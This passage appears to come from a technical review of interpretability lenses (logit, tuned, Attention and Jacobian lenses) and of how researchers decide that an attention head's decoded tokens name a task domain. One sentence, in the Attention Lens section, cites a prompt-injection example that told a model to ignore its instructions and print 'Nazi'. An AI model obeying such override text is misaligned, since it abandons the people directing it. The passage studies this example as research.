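| (1, 3, 0), one task | (3, 1.3, 0) | **6.00** | 5.79 | 5.60 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| (1, 0, 3), another task | (0, 1, 3) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **6.00** |

From its weights, this head looks like it maps Japan to its capital, but on the two prompts it writes "city" and "company". The arithmetic is correct in both cases. However, the matrix has one row per token, so if no token's embedding points in the direction of the task signal, no row will show what the head does with that signal. Something like this has to happen in Llama's head 25 of layer 16, which writes "cities" or "companies" depending on the task, because a fixed matrix needs different inputs to produce different outputs.

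In real models, some of that signal comes from other heads. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition. One head moves information that an earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts like a single new head. Zhang and colleagues think the logit lens is limited mainly by its assumption of shared coordinates. Decoding a head from its weights requires this kind of assumption twice, for what the head writes and for what it reads.

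A label from the weights can also be correct but omit most of what the head does. Gould and colleagues measured where the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B improved the model's predictions on ordinary text. Succession accounted for 38% of the benefit. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology", and predict "third" after an earlier "first".

### Choosing between them

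It is better to start from the weights when the relation is known, can be written as pairs of single tokens, and could be implemented anywhere in the model. In GPT-2 medium, MAPS recovered every head that an earlier study of capitals had identified and found 15 more, which may matter for prompts the study didn't use. The single-token requirement is a fairly minor limitation, since the correlation was about as high or higher in 53 of 64 cases when Elhelo and Geva repeated their comparison with names that split into several tokens. The method works less well in early layers, where GPT-4o found patterns in only 20% to 60% of the heads.

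To support a claim about how a model represents a task, a researcher has to decode the head's output on prompts. The weights are the same whether the prompt contains an instruction or a list of examples, so they can't show whether the head produces the same output for both.

The weights can still help explain a match after it has been found. For head 25 of layer 16, the rows for "London" and "Seoul" would be worth computing. If "cities" ranks near the top of both, the head could write "cities" just by attending to a city's name, whether in a travel article or a list of capitals, so the word would be weak evidence that the head represents a task. If "cities" is nowhere near the top of either, the names alone don't explain the output, and the next step would be to examine what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

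## Correcting or replacing the logit lens

When a model's middle layers don't use the same coordinates as its output, the logit lens often gives noise. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but gives implausible predictions on several other models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

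Comparing which dimensions of the residual stream vary together at each layer shows how much the coordinates change. In Pythia 12B, these patterns became less alike the further apart two layers were, and the final layer often differed sharply from those before it. The logit lens also favors some words regardless of the text. Averaged over many passages, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

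### Lenses trained to predict the output

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, adds a learned matrix and a learned constant for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates, and the constant $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the lens's predictions to the model's final predictions as closely as possible. It takes 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, and the model's weights stay fixed. The trained lens predicted the output better than the logit lens in every model tested, and its bias was much smaller.

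They built it for the whole stream, and it doesn't apply as well to a single head. The constant would affect every head's list regardless of what the head wrote, much like the LayerNorm bias in GPT-2. A researcher could leave it out, but the matrix was trained to work with the constant, on vectors that contain the output of every earlier layer.

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, instead trained a separate lens for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each lens maps its head's output to vocabulary scores without using the model's unembedding matrix, and is trained to match the model's final output. Together, the lenses have about 5.5 billion parameters, over thirty times as many as the model, and took roughly 14,000 GPU-hours to train. A year later, GPT-2 small was still the only model with trained lenses, according to *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024).

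One of Sakarvadia and colleagues' examples suggests a problem with the training objective. When the prompt asked for a grammar correction, the lens for head 8 of layer 9 gave a line break, an opening bracket, "and", "a" and "in". These are common tokens, and a lens trained to predict the next token tends to output common tokens when the head carries little relevant information. When the prompt also told the model to ignore its instructions and print "Nazi", the lens gave "German" and "Holocaust". They also doubted the objective, and suggested training lenses for relevance to the input instead.

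The objective can also make a lexical task head look like a retrieval head, which is a worse problem for a study of task representations. Suppose a head writes "city" whenever the model is about to name a capital. The model's next token will be a name like "Tokyo" or "Paris" and almost never "city", so a lens that decodes the head's vector as "city" scores poorly in training. Training therefore pushes the lens to decode the vector as likely answers instead.

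Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On one prompt that requires two steps of recall, their own lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red" at successively higher layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward, with "Mars" lower in its list at some layers. They also found that in early layers the tuned lens's matrix changes almost nothing, and that nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant, which doesn't depend on the input.

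### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the training objective with a measurement. They asked how a small change to the stream at one layer would change the stream at the end of the model. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, gives the answer for one prompt and one pair of positions. The Jacobian lens uses the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

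Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average is over both positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's pretraining data. Each passage requires one forward pass, then one backward pass for every coordinate of the final stream. A model the size of Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 backward passes per passage, although each pass covers all layers.

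To read a vector, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then continues as with the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The softmax only converts scores into probabilities, so it doesn't affect the order of the words. Without $J_\ell$, the formula is the logit lens.

Both kinds of averaging help a domain label show up. On "The capital city of Japan is", strengthening the model's representation of "city" may do little to make it say "city". In other contexts the same change might well lead the model to say it, perhaps several words later. The average captures this general tendency, whereas the Jacobian for a single prompt would mix it with how the model is using the concept at that moment.

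In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens gives coherent content only from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below that range the token lists are mostly noise, and above it they give the next token. Between about 38% and 58%, the Jacobian lens starts to recover intermediate concepts that the logit lens largely misses, and from about 62% the two increasingly agree.

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to read "opposite" and "cities" at layers 13 and 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. If that model had the same proportions, both layers would fall in the range where the lens does poorly. The boundaries may be different in Llama, or single heads may be easier to read than the whole residual stream. Most heads at this depth may also be unreadable, and a search through 1,024 heads may have picked out the exceptions.

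### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses quantitatively on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. They measured how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step recall and word association, but substantial for arithmetic, rhyme, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was only a period or a line break.

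The order reversed when they measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. So a lens can predict the next token poorly and still be better for finding a concept like "city".

They also edited the stream along the words' directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. When they swapped the stream's component along the "spider" direction for one along "ant", the answer became "6". Such swaps changed the answer as intended on 70% of 50 two-step prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using directions from the other two lenses worked less often.

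Some of their readings closely resemble task labels. When a prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens gave "opposite" before any word for "big". This resembles what Yang and colleagues saw in head 22 of layer 13, though here the word came from the whole residual stream of a different model.

A word's absence from the lens is much weaker evidence about what the model represents than its presence. In another experiment, the model read a passage in the past tense and continued it in the right tense, yet "past" never appeared in the lens. When the model was instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as it read the same passage. The information was there in both cases, but it was readable through the lens only when the model had to name the property. Little of the stream's content is in this readable form, since combinations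 of the lens's word directions account for at most 10% of the stream's variation after subtracting what random directions would explain.

A label also has to be a single token. The idea of blackmail shows up only as "black", because the full word takes more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues describe a variant that handles longer words, built by averaging the model's activations just before each word would appear. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

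### Applying the map to one head

Because $J_\ell$ is a matrix, we can multiply it by a head output $a$ just as easily as by the whole stream. If the average covers only the current position, a variant that Gurnee and colleagues also tested, the result splits into the head output itself and an estimate of $R(a)$, the later layers' response to it:

$$J_\ell\, a = a + D_\ell\, a$$

The matrix $D_\ell$ is the average derivative of everything the later layers add, so $D_\ell a$ is only a rough, linear estimate.

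How rough the estimate is can be seen in the toy model, whose head writes (1, 0.1, 0). Suppose that on one prompt in ten, later layers respond to the first coordinate by adding five times its value to the second, and that on the rest they do nothing. The average response is 0.5, so the Jacobian lens turns the head output into (1, 0.6, 0). Without normalization, the scores are:

| Token | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | True effect, nine prompts in ten | True effect, one prompt in ten |
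|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | **2.00** | 2.00 | **2.00** | 2.00 |
| cities | 1.83 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 3.33 |
| Tokyo | 1.20 | **2.20** | 1.20 | **11.20** |
| the | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 3.05 |
| company | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Jacobian lens ranks "Tokyo" first, which is wrong for most prompts and greatly understates the effect on the others. Yang and colleagues propose that retrieval heads respond to the label, and their response would be of this kind because it depends on the country in the prompt. Averaged over ordinary text, this response might appear as a slight boost to many cities, or not at all.

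An attention head in layer 16 writes to the stream before that layer's feed-forward network does, so a map fitted to the stream after layer 16 leaves out the network's response to the head. To include that response, the researcher would compute the derivatives from the point just after attention.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens can read any direction in the stream, but for heads they applied it to the weights rather than to what a head writes on a given prompt. They combined each of a head's weight matrices with the lens and ranked the tokens by the length of their rows in the result. For one head, the top-ranked tokens were British spellings such as "colour" and "centre" on the query side, a mixture of British spellings and country names on the key side, and "Australian" and "Canadian" on the value and output sides. On real text, the head attended from British spellings back to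 nearby words for Commonwealth countries. Like other readings from weights, this one can't show what the head writes when the task changes.

### Whether the rest of the model uses these directions

"City" can guide later layers only if they can read it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in general by feeding single directions into feed-forward networks and measuring the size of the output. In the middle layers, the lens's word directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that individual neurons write produced outputs no larger than random ones did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that feeding in one direction by itself is artificial, since a network's response normally depends on everything else in the stream.

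The neurons' weights show a similar pattern. Gurnee and colleagues matched each neuron against a pool of directions, half from words and half from neurons in neighboring layers. A word direction was the closest match for about 15% of neurons in early layers and 60% to 65% in middle layers. When they compared directions that aligned with the lens to different degrees, reading connections were strongest early in the middle range and writing connections later.

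Some heads also specialize in copying these directions from one position to another. Removing the top 1% of such heads left 67% of the lens's top 25 words in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. It changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

These results make it more plausible that later layers read a word like "cities" when a head writes it. But they come from Claude models and concern thousands of word directions together, so they can't show whether Llama's retrieval heads use the vector that head 25 of layer 16 writes.

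### Replications, and a dependence on the fitting text

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher. The reviewer's team fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages. They reproduced the results for other languages and misspelled words. They also counted word association as a success despite low scores, because their test accepted only one answer per prompt. Rhyme and arithmetic did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or a weaker model.

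Their result for two-step recall is the most relevant to domain labels. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The reviewer suspects that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions, so swapping "France" partly swaps "Paris" too. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain if swapping the intermediate is only a weaker way of swapping the answer. A researcher who intervenes on "city" in a new model would have to repeat that check, since "city" and "Tokyo" may also have related directions.

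The reviewer found the main findings persuasive and expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, though with many false positives. They attribute most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions. Versions that used the current position alone did only slightly better than the logit lens.

The test that confirmed the Jacobian lens's exact match with the logit lens also compared the two on GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This counts less against the Jacobian lens because Gurnee and colleagues also found it poor at predicting the next token, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It is harder to explain why the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where its averaging should help. The test didn't look for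 intermediate concepts, so whether the Jacobian lens finds them in models this small remains open.

A different objection applies even when the lens works. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted Jacobian lenses to the same model on texts in different languages and used them to read identical vectors. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English gave "London" and the one fitted on Chinese gave the Chinese word for London. Across 80 prompts, they measured how often two lenses disagreed about the top token:

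| Model | Lenses compared | Disagreement, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 64% to 100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two sets of English texts | 1% to 8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two sets of Chinese texts | 2% to 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 51% to 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 29% to 80% |

Resampling texts in the same language made little difference, so most of the disagreement must come from the choice of language. Tripling the number of texts on Qwen left the rates about the same. As He and colleagues argue, English words in a lens's output therefore don't show that the model is computing in English.

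Much of the disagreement seems to be between words with related meanings. He et al. split the unembedding rows into a large set of shared components, so that "London" and its Chinese equivalent can have a component in common. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same component contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75% of prompts. When the top tokens differed, the main component was the same in 44% of cases across the layers tested.

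If two lenses' decodings of a head that writes domain labels differ only in language, a researcher who counts the Chinese word for "city" as a match will get similar results from either lens. With an English-only word list, the same head could pass the test with one lens and fail with the other. Reading instructions and examples through the same lens keeps the fitting text the same for both, but it doesn't show whether their decodings would still agree under a different lens.

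### Descriptions in sentences

Some methods produce sentences instead of ranked words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers two of them. Patchscopes has the language model explain its own internal vectors, and LatentQA fine-tunes a model to describe them. A sentence could specify that the task is to name a country's capital, which the single decoded word "cities" cannot do. But a capable model that detects "Japan" and "Tokyo" in a vector could infer the task from them without detecting any encoding of the task itself. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods can produce content that isn't grounded in the activations. They are particularly wary of natural-language autoencoders, in which one model describes a vector and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Because the two models train together, the second can adapt to details that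 the first invents. A sensible control is to give the describing model the prompt without the vector and check whether its description is just as good.

### Choosing a lens

The lenses differ in what a researcher has to assume, and their typical errors follow from those assumptions:

| Lens | Assumption | Cost of fitting | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The layer already uses the output's coordinates | None | Noise in earlier layers, and words that the unembedding matrix favors |
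| Tuned lens | The best reading is the one that predicts the output | About 66 million tokens of training text | The answer in place of the label |
| Attention Lens | The same, for each head separately | About 14,000 GPU-hours for GPT-2 small | Common words, or likely answers that the head did not write |
| Jacobian lens | Later layers respond to a vector in roughly the same way in every context | About 11 GPU-hours for 100 passages on a model with 9 billion parameters | Words that depend on the fitting text, or average effects that don't occur on this prompt |

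The figure for the Jacobian lens is the number of hours one of He and colleagues' fits took on an A40 graphics card. Fitting time grows roughly in proportion to the number of passages. Gurnee and colleagues found that a Jacobian lens fitted on as few as ten passages beat the other two lenses on Sonnet 4.5, so fitting time is not a major obstacle for a model like Llama-3.1-8B.

The logit lens is a sensible first reading for head 25 of layer 16, because it needs no fitting and gives the head's direct contribution. At that depth a Jacobian lens is worth adding, preferably fitted separately on two different corpora. If "cities" stays near the top of all three lists, it is unlikely to be an artifact of any one lens. The same agreement would mean little in the last few layers, where the lenses give nearly identical results for any vector.

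## Deciding that a list of tokens names a domain

A lens turns a head's output into a ranked list of tokens, and someone has to decide whether the list names a domain. This is easy for "Cities", "Cities", "towns". On the prompt "What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's", head 13 of layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to "Quiz", "company", "itors", "ce" and "URI", which is much harder to judge.

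Yang and colleagues settle such cases with a fixed rule. For each of their 17 tasks, they drew up a list of words that describe the task. A head qualifies as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least $n = 1$ of its top $k = 10$ tokens is on the list. It qualifies for a prompting style if it does so on at least $p = 10\%$ of that style's prompts for the task. The Game Boy head qualifies on its prompt because its second-ranked token, "company", is on the list.

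### The word lists and what they let through

The lists differ a good deal in length, partly because some include more variants in capitalization and spacing:

| Task | Words on the list, leaving out variants | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | German, Deutsch | 3 |
| Antonym | reverse, opposing, opposite, a Chinese word for "reverse" | 8 |
| Country to capital | city, cities, capital, capitals | 14 |
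| Person to instrument | instrument, device, apparatus | 18 |
| Product to producer | company, firm, corporation, organisation, institution, manufacturers, producer | 22 |

Head 25 of layer 16, whose output on capitals is so tidy, is much less tidy on some other tasks:

| Prompt | Top five tokens |
|---|---|
| Examples of capitals | cities, Cities, towns, cities, "city" in Chinese |
| Examples of landmarks and their countries | countries, avel, nations, icles, places |
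| Examples of national parks and their countries | countries, avel, ritt, oot, "country" in Japanese |
| "The instrument Tom Fletcher plays is the" | azzi, Seeder, "tomb" in Chinese, instruments, pillar |

All four outputs pass. A reader would probably accept the first two without a list and reject the last, where "instruments" appears between words for a tomb and a pillar. A loose rule is reasonable for a first search, since later tests can remove heads that don't matter. But two heads can both count as "lexical task heads for instruments" even if one writes little except "instrument" and the other writes it once among unrelated fragments.

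Yang and colleagues varied all three numbers in the rule on Llama-3.1-8B. Raising $n$ or $p$ gave fewer heads, and raising $k$ gave more. This was to be expected, because any head that passes a stricter version of the rule also passes a looser one. A claim about sharing depends on whether the heads that pass a stricter rule are still the same ones for instructions and for examples, which the number of heads doesn't show.

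Their other check is more informative. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective, so they also had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI write its own lists, and found comparable heads with them. Some words on the original lists, such as "Multiplicity" for plurals and the British spelling "organisation" for producers, also appear in the published decodings, so the outputs may have influenced the lists. The check makes it unlikely that the results depend on a few such words. But it can't show that "city" describes the task of naming capitals, since any sensible list for that task would include it.

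### How many heads would pass by luck

Suppose that a head's top ten tokens were a random draw from the vocabulary. With $m$ words on the list, $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $H$ heads, the expected number of heads that pass on one prompt is roughly

$$H \cdot \frac{m\,k}{V} = 1{,}024 \times \frac{15 \times 10}{128{,}000} = 1.2$$

Each entry on the list adds 0.08 to the expected number of heads that match by chance, so the expected number is about 0.2 for the German list and about 1.8 for the producer list.

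The effect of the 10%-of-prompts requirement on this figure depends on whether a head's chance matches are independent across prompts. If they are, a head would almost never get ten chance matches in 100 prompts, so the expected number of heads passing by chance would be practically zero. With only ten prompts, a single match is enough, and about 12 heads would pass. If instead a head writes much the same tokens on every prompt, a chance match on one prompt recurs on all the others, and the expected number stays at 1.2 however many prompts the researcher adds.

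The calculation helps rule out matches that come from drawing tokens evenly at random, but it is the wrong baseline because heads don't draw tokens evenly from the vocabulary. As described earlier, head 17 of layer 31 writes "wrong" and "same" on prompts for different tasks. On a prompt with examples of the next item in a sequence, its top five also include "following", which is on the list for that task. So a head that generally tends to write small function-like words would pass far more often than a random draw suggests.

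Variants of one word also tend to rank high or low together. If "city", "City" and "cities" always reach the top ten as a group, the average number of matching tokens stays the same, but fewer heads contain them. This makes the uniform figure too high for some lists, while common words make it too low for others.

The most serious problem is the subject of the text. Prompts about Japan, England and Korea are full of geography, and a head that writes geographical words on any such text will hit "city" quite often, with or without a task. A good baseline has to keep the heads and the prompts as they are and break only the link between prompt and list. There are two easy ways to do this:

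- Score the same outputs with another task's list. If the currency list matches as many heads on capital prompts as the city list does, the matches say little about capitals.
- Shuffle the 17 lists among the tasks many times and recount. The true pairing should give more matches than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

Both need to account for list length, because the producer list has seven times as many chances to match as the German one. They also need to account for related tasks. Every capital prompt contains a country, so a match between capital prompts and the "country" list wouldn't be an accident, but it would show that a head can pass when its tokens name the domain of the input.

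A human reader or a language model judge also needs a baseline, because someone who knows the task can find a hint of it in almost any list. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) addressed this problem in *Reading Between the Dots*, where they decoded hidden arithmetic and recalled facts from two large open models. They subtracted each token's average score across examples, which removes words that come up every time, and gave the top 50 remaining tokens to a language model. The best judge recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values. To check that it wasn't working them out from the kind of task, they also gave it lists with the true values deleted, and concluded that it had relied on candidates that were really in the lists. For task labels, the equivalent would be to delete the listed words, or to give the judge decodings from a different task, and see how often it still reports the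 expected domain.

### Related tokens and repeated evidence

A top five of "cities", "Cities", "towns", "cities" and the Chinese word for "city" is closer to one piece of evidence than five. Related words have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so a vector that points toward one of them also points toward the rest.

Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that a head's output has a cosine of 0.15 with the row for "cities", that the rows for "cities" and "towns" have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and that all rows are equally long. If nothing else connects the output with "towns", its expected cosine with that row is

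$$0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075$$

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions is typically about 0.016, and only about ten of 128,000 tokens would exceed 0.059 by chance. So "towns" would usually reach the top ten just because "cities" did.

Raising $n$ from one to three tightens the rule less than it seems to, because the second and third matches are often variants of the first, such as "Cities" and "cities" without a space. How much the rule tightens also depends on how many variants the list happens to include. Merging the variants of each word before counting distinct words would be better, although even "firm" and "company" are hardly independent.

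### A word or a concept

Several of the heads decode to tokens in more than one language. On a prompt with examples of antonyms, head 22 of layer 13 decodes to "reverse" and "opposite" in English, followed by words for "reverse" in Vietnamese and Chinese. This could mean that the head's output represents a concept that isn't specific to one language, but the tokens alone don't establish this.

Researchers have argued over a broader version of this question since *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which examined the English words that appear in Llama 2's middle layers when it translates from French into Chinese. The paper favors the explanation that the model works with concepts whose vectors lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than that it translates into English first.

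Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) give English a larger role in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. Using the logit lens, they found that meaningful words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences first appear in a form close to English. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, also worked better when computed from English text than from text in the language of the prompt. By contrast, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) classified the top ten tokens at each layer by language. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, but the mix of languages was more diverse in BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, and within each model the mix hardly depended on the prompt's language. The paper takes this as a sign of a shared concept space that need not match any one language.

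All three rely at least partly on the logit lens, which can't easily separate the two views. If the rows for "city" and its Chinese equivalent are similar, either a vector for the English word or one for the concept will decode to both words. Patching tests the difference more directly. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) inserted activations from a German-to-Italian translation prompt into a French-to-Chinese one and tracked which concept came out in which language. It found evidence of concepts that the model represents separately from language.

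For these heads, "cities" is best read as the nearest English name for whatever the head writes. This reading means that a list of equivalents in other languages adds little support for the claim that the head names a domain, but it doesn't undermine that claim.

### Echo or inference

A head can produce "city" on "The capital city of Japan is" by copying it from the prompt. The study's instructions nearly always allow this kind of copying. All six instructions for capitals contain "capital", which is on the list, and three also contain "city". All six for producers contain "company", and all six for French contain "French". Antonyms are the only one of the 17 tasks where most instructions avoid every listed word. Of the six antonym instructions, four use "antonym", one uses "antithesis", and only one uses "opposite".

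Some heads clearly echo the prompt. On "The antonym of push is", two late heads decode to "ant", "Ant" and "ANT", evidently the first piece of the word "antonym". On a question about the plural of "mouse", two others give "pl" and "Pl". These fragments aren't on the lists, so they don't cause false matches. On a prompt about the Game Boy Advance, the top five tokens for head 29 of layer 22 include "game" four times and "company" once, and both words are in the prompt.

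Even antonyms are not entirely reliable evidence, because a head can copy a word's meaning without its spelling. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in four models. They gave each model a string of random tokens, then a word of several tokens such as "waxwing", then the same random string again. They patched one head at a time to see which raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that does this before the model has written the first token is presumably carrying the whole word. These "concept induction heads" attend to the end of a word, where models tend to store its meaning.

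Removing these heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. When Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads in Llama-2-7b from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model wrote "child" in Chinese. The output of such a head could decode to "cities", "towns" and a Chinese word for "city" when the head attends to "city" in an instruction, or to "opposite" when it attends to "antonym".

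Example-based prompts are much better evidence, since "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" has no word for "city" to copy in either sense. But heads can still echo words from the examples. In one antonym prompt, the pair "revoke: grant" comes just before the query, and head 14 of layer 25 decodes to "Rev", "rev" and "revoke". A reader looking for a task label could take "Rev" for the start of "reverse". The examples for national parks all contain the phrase "National Park". Several heads there decode to "national", and one decoding is "federal", "national", "nation". Since "nation" is on the list for countries, an echo of the park's name can pass as a label for the task.

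When a word is already in the prompt, decoding it from a head is poor evidence that the model has formed a representation of anything. Copying wouldn't rule out a shared representation, since a head might copy "city" from an instruction, infer it from examples, and pass the same vector to later layers in both cases. One way to test for copying is to leave the listed words out of the prompt and ask, for example, where Japan's government has its seat. Another is to put a listed word into a prompt for a different task, such as "The currency used in the city of Osaka is". If the head still writes "cities", it is copying from the prompt, whereas "currencies" would indicate that its output depends on the task.

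### Answer type or task

Even if a head passes all of this and writes "cities" on example-based prompts far more often than any baseline predicts, it may be writing only the type of answer the prompt requires, since "city" fits a country's largest city as well as its capital. Head 25 of layer 16 writes "cities", "companies", "countries" and "instruments", just as such a head would. The study's two tasks with countries as answers, one for parks and one for landmarks, would also be expected to decode alike, and their word lists are nearly identical.

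The decodings for capitals give a small hint of this. The word "capital" would tell the two city tasks apart. One of the heads that Yang and colleagues print for this task decodes to "capital", on the instruction that contains the word. The heads they print for the example-based prompt decode to "cities", "towns", "location" and "travel". They chose these few heads for illustration, so the pattern may not hold in general. But their rule can't detect it, because it counts "city" and "capital" equally.

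In another of their tasks, the model sees pairs of numbers and has to pick the even one, as in [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4. The heads shown for this task decode to "pair", "two", "duo" and "couple". These words might loosely reflect evenness, but they also describe every input in the prompt, whichever number the model is supposed to pick.

Research on how models recall facts gives an independent reason to expect answer types. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) showed that, for many relations, multiplying the subject's vector by a single matrix and adding a constant vector approximates how the model gets to the answer. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation. If the matrices encoded distinct relations, each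 should work only on its own relation's subjects.

Many of the matrices also worked on other relations whose answers shared a property. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were right about 65% of the time on one another's subjects. The occupation matrix did better on characteristics than the matrix made for them. Relations with countries as answers formed a similar group, and Llama-3.1-8B also had such groups. Christ and colleagues conclude that the matrices extract broad properties, such as "country of X", and not particular relations. Each matrix summarizes many layers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a single head, but it makes it plausible that a model would represent that the expected answer is a country.

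The best evidence against a pure answer-type account comes from tasks whose answers are of the same type. The next and previous items in a sequence are both members of that sequence, but head 29 of layer 20 decodes to "next" and "tomorrow" on next-item examples and to "yesterday" and "previous" on previous-item examples. None of these words is in either prompt. Head 20 of layer 17 decodes to "opposite" and "contrary" when the instruction asks for an antonym and to "equivalent" when it asks for a synonym, though in this case the head could be copying the meaning of the instruction.

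So the objection doesn't apply equally to every task. The listed words mostly name the relation between input and output for antonyms, synonyms, next items and previous items, but for the other 13 tasks they mostly name a property of the answer, such as being a city, a French word or a past-tense verb. An average over all 17 tasks combines these two kinds of description.

To find out which of these a head writes, a researcher needs two tasks with the same inputs and the same type of answer. Capital and largest city fit, and the dataset from *Linearity of Relation Decoding* includes both, with 24 different answers each. A third task, such as currency, keeps the inputs and changes the type of answer. The possible accounts then make different predictions about the head's output:

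| What the head writes | Capital against largest city | Capital against currency |
|---|---|---|
| Something about the input | Same | Same |
| The type of answer | Same | Different |
| The task | Different | Different |

"Japan: Tokyo" is a correct example of both the capital task and the largest-city task, so a prompt made of such pairs doesn't show which task is meant. Every example and query has to use a country whose largest city is not its capital, such as Australia, Brazil or Turkey. Few of the original 24 pairs would qualify, so the researcher would have to add more. The test should rely mainly on prompts made of examples, because a head could copy "largest" from prompts that give instructions.

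Two outputs can share their top tokens and still differ, so the comparison should also go beyond the top ten. One way is to train a simple classifier to distinguish the two tasks using the head's output on some countries, then test it on others. Yang and colleagues compared capitals with a related task, currencies, in their patching experiments, but these are different types of answer, so a head that writes only the type of answer could produce the same result.

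### When the tokens are members of the domain

Some heads write "Paris" and "London" instead of "cities", so a list of category labels will miss them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) developed Task Subspace Logit Attribution for such heads in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. (This is a different Yang from the one behind the lexical-task-head study.) Their tasks are mostly classification from eight examples, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative". They distinguish recognizing the set of possible labels from learning which label belongs to which text.

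The simplest way to find heads that recognize the labels would be to add up each head's direct contributions to the label tokens. But the result then depends on the exact words. A head that raises "positive" and "negative" might do less for "favourable" and "unfavourable", although the task is the same. Yang, Cho and Inoue instead take the unembedding directions of all the labels as the columns of a matrix $U_Y$, and measure how much of the head's output $a$ lies in the subspace that they span:

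$$\text{recognition score} = \lVert P_Y\, a \rVert, \qquad P_Y = U_Y\,(U_Y^\top U_Y)^{-1}\,U_Y^\top$$

A second score measures how far the part inside the subspace favors the correct label $y^*$ over the wrong labels $y'$:

$$\text{learning score} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P_Y\, a \rVert}$$

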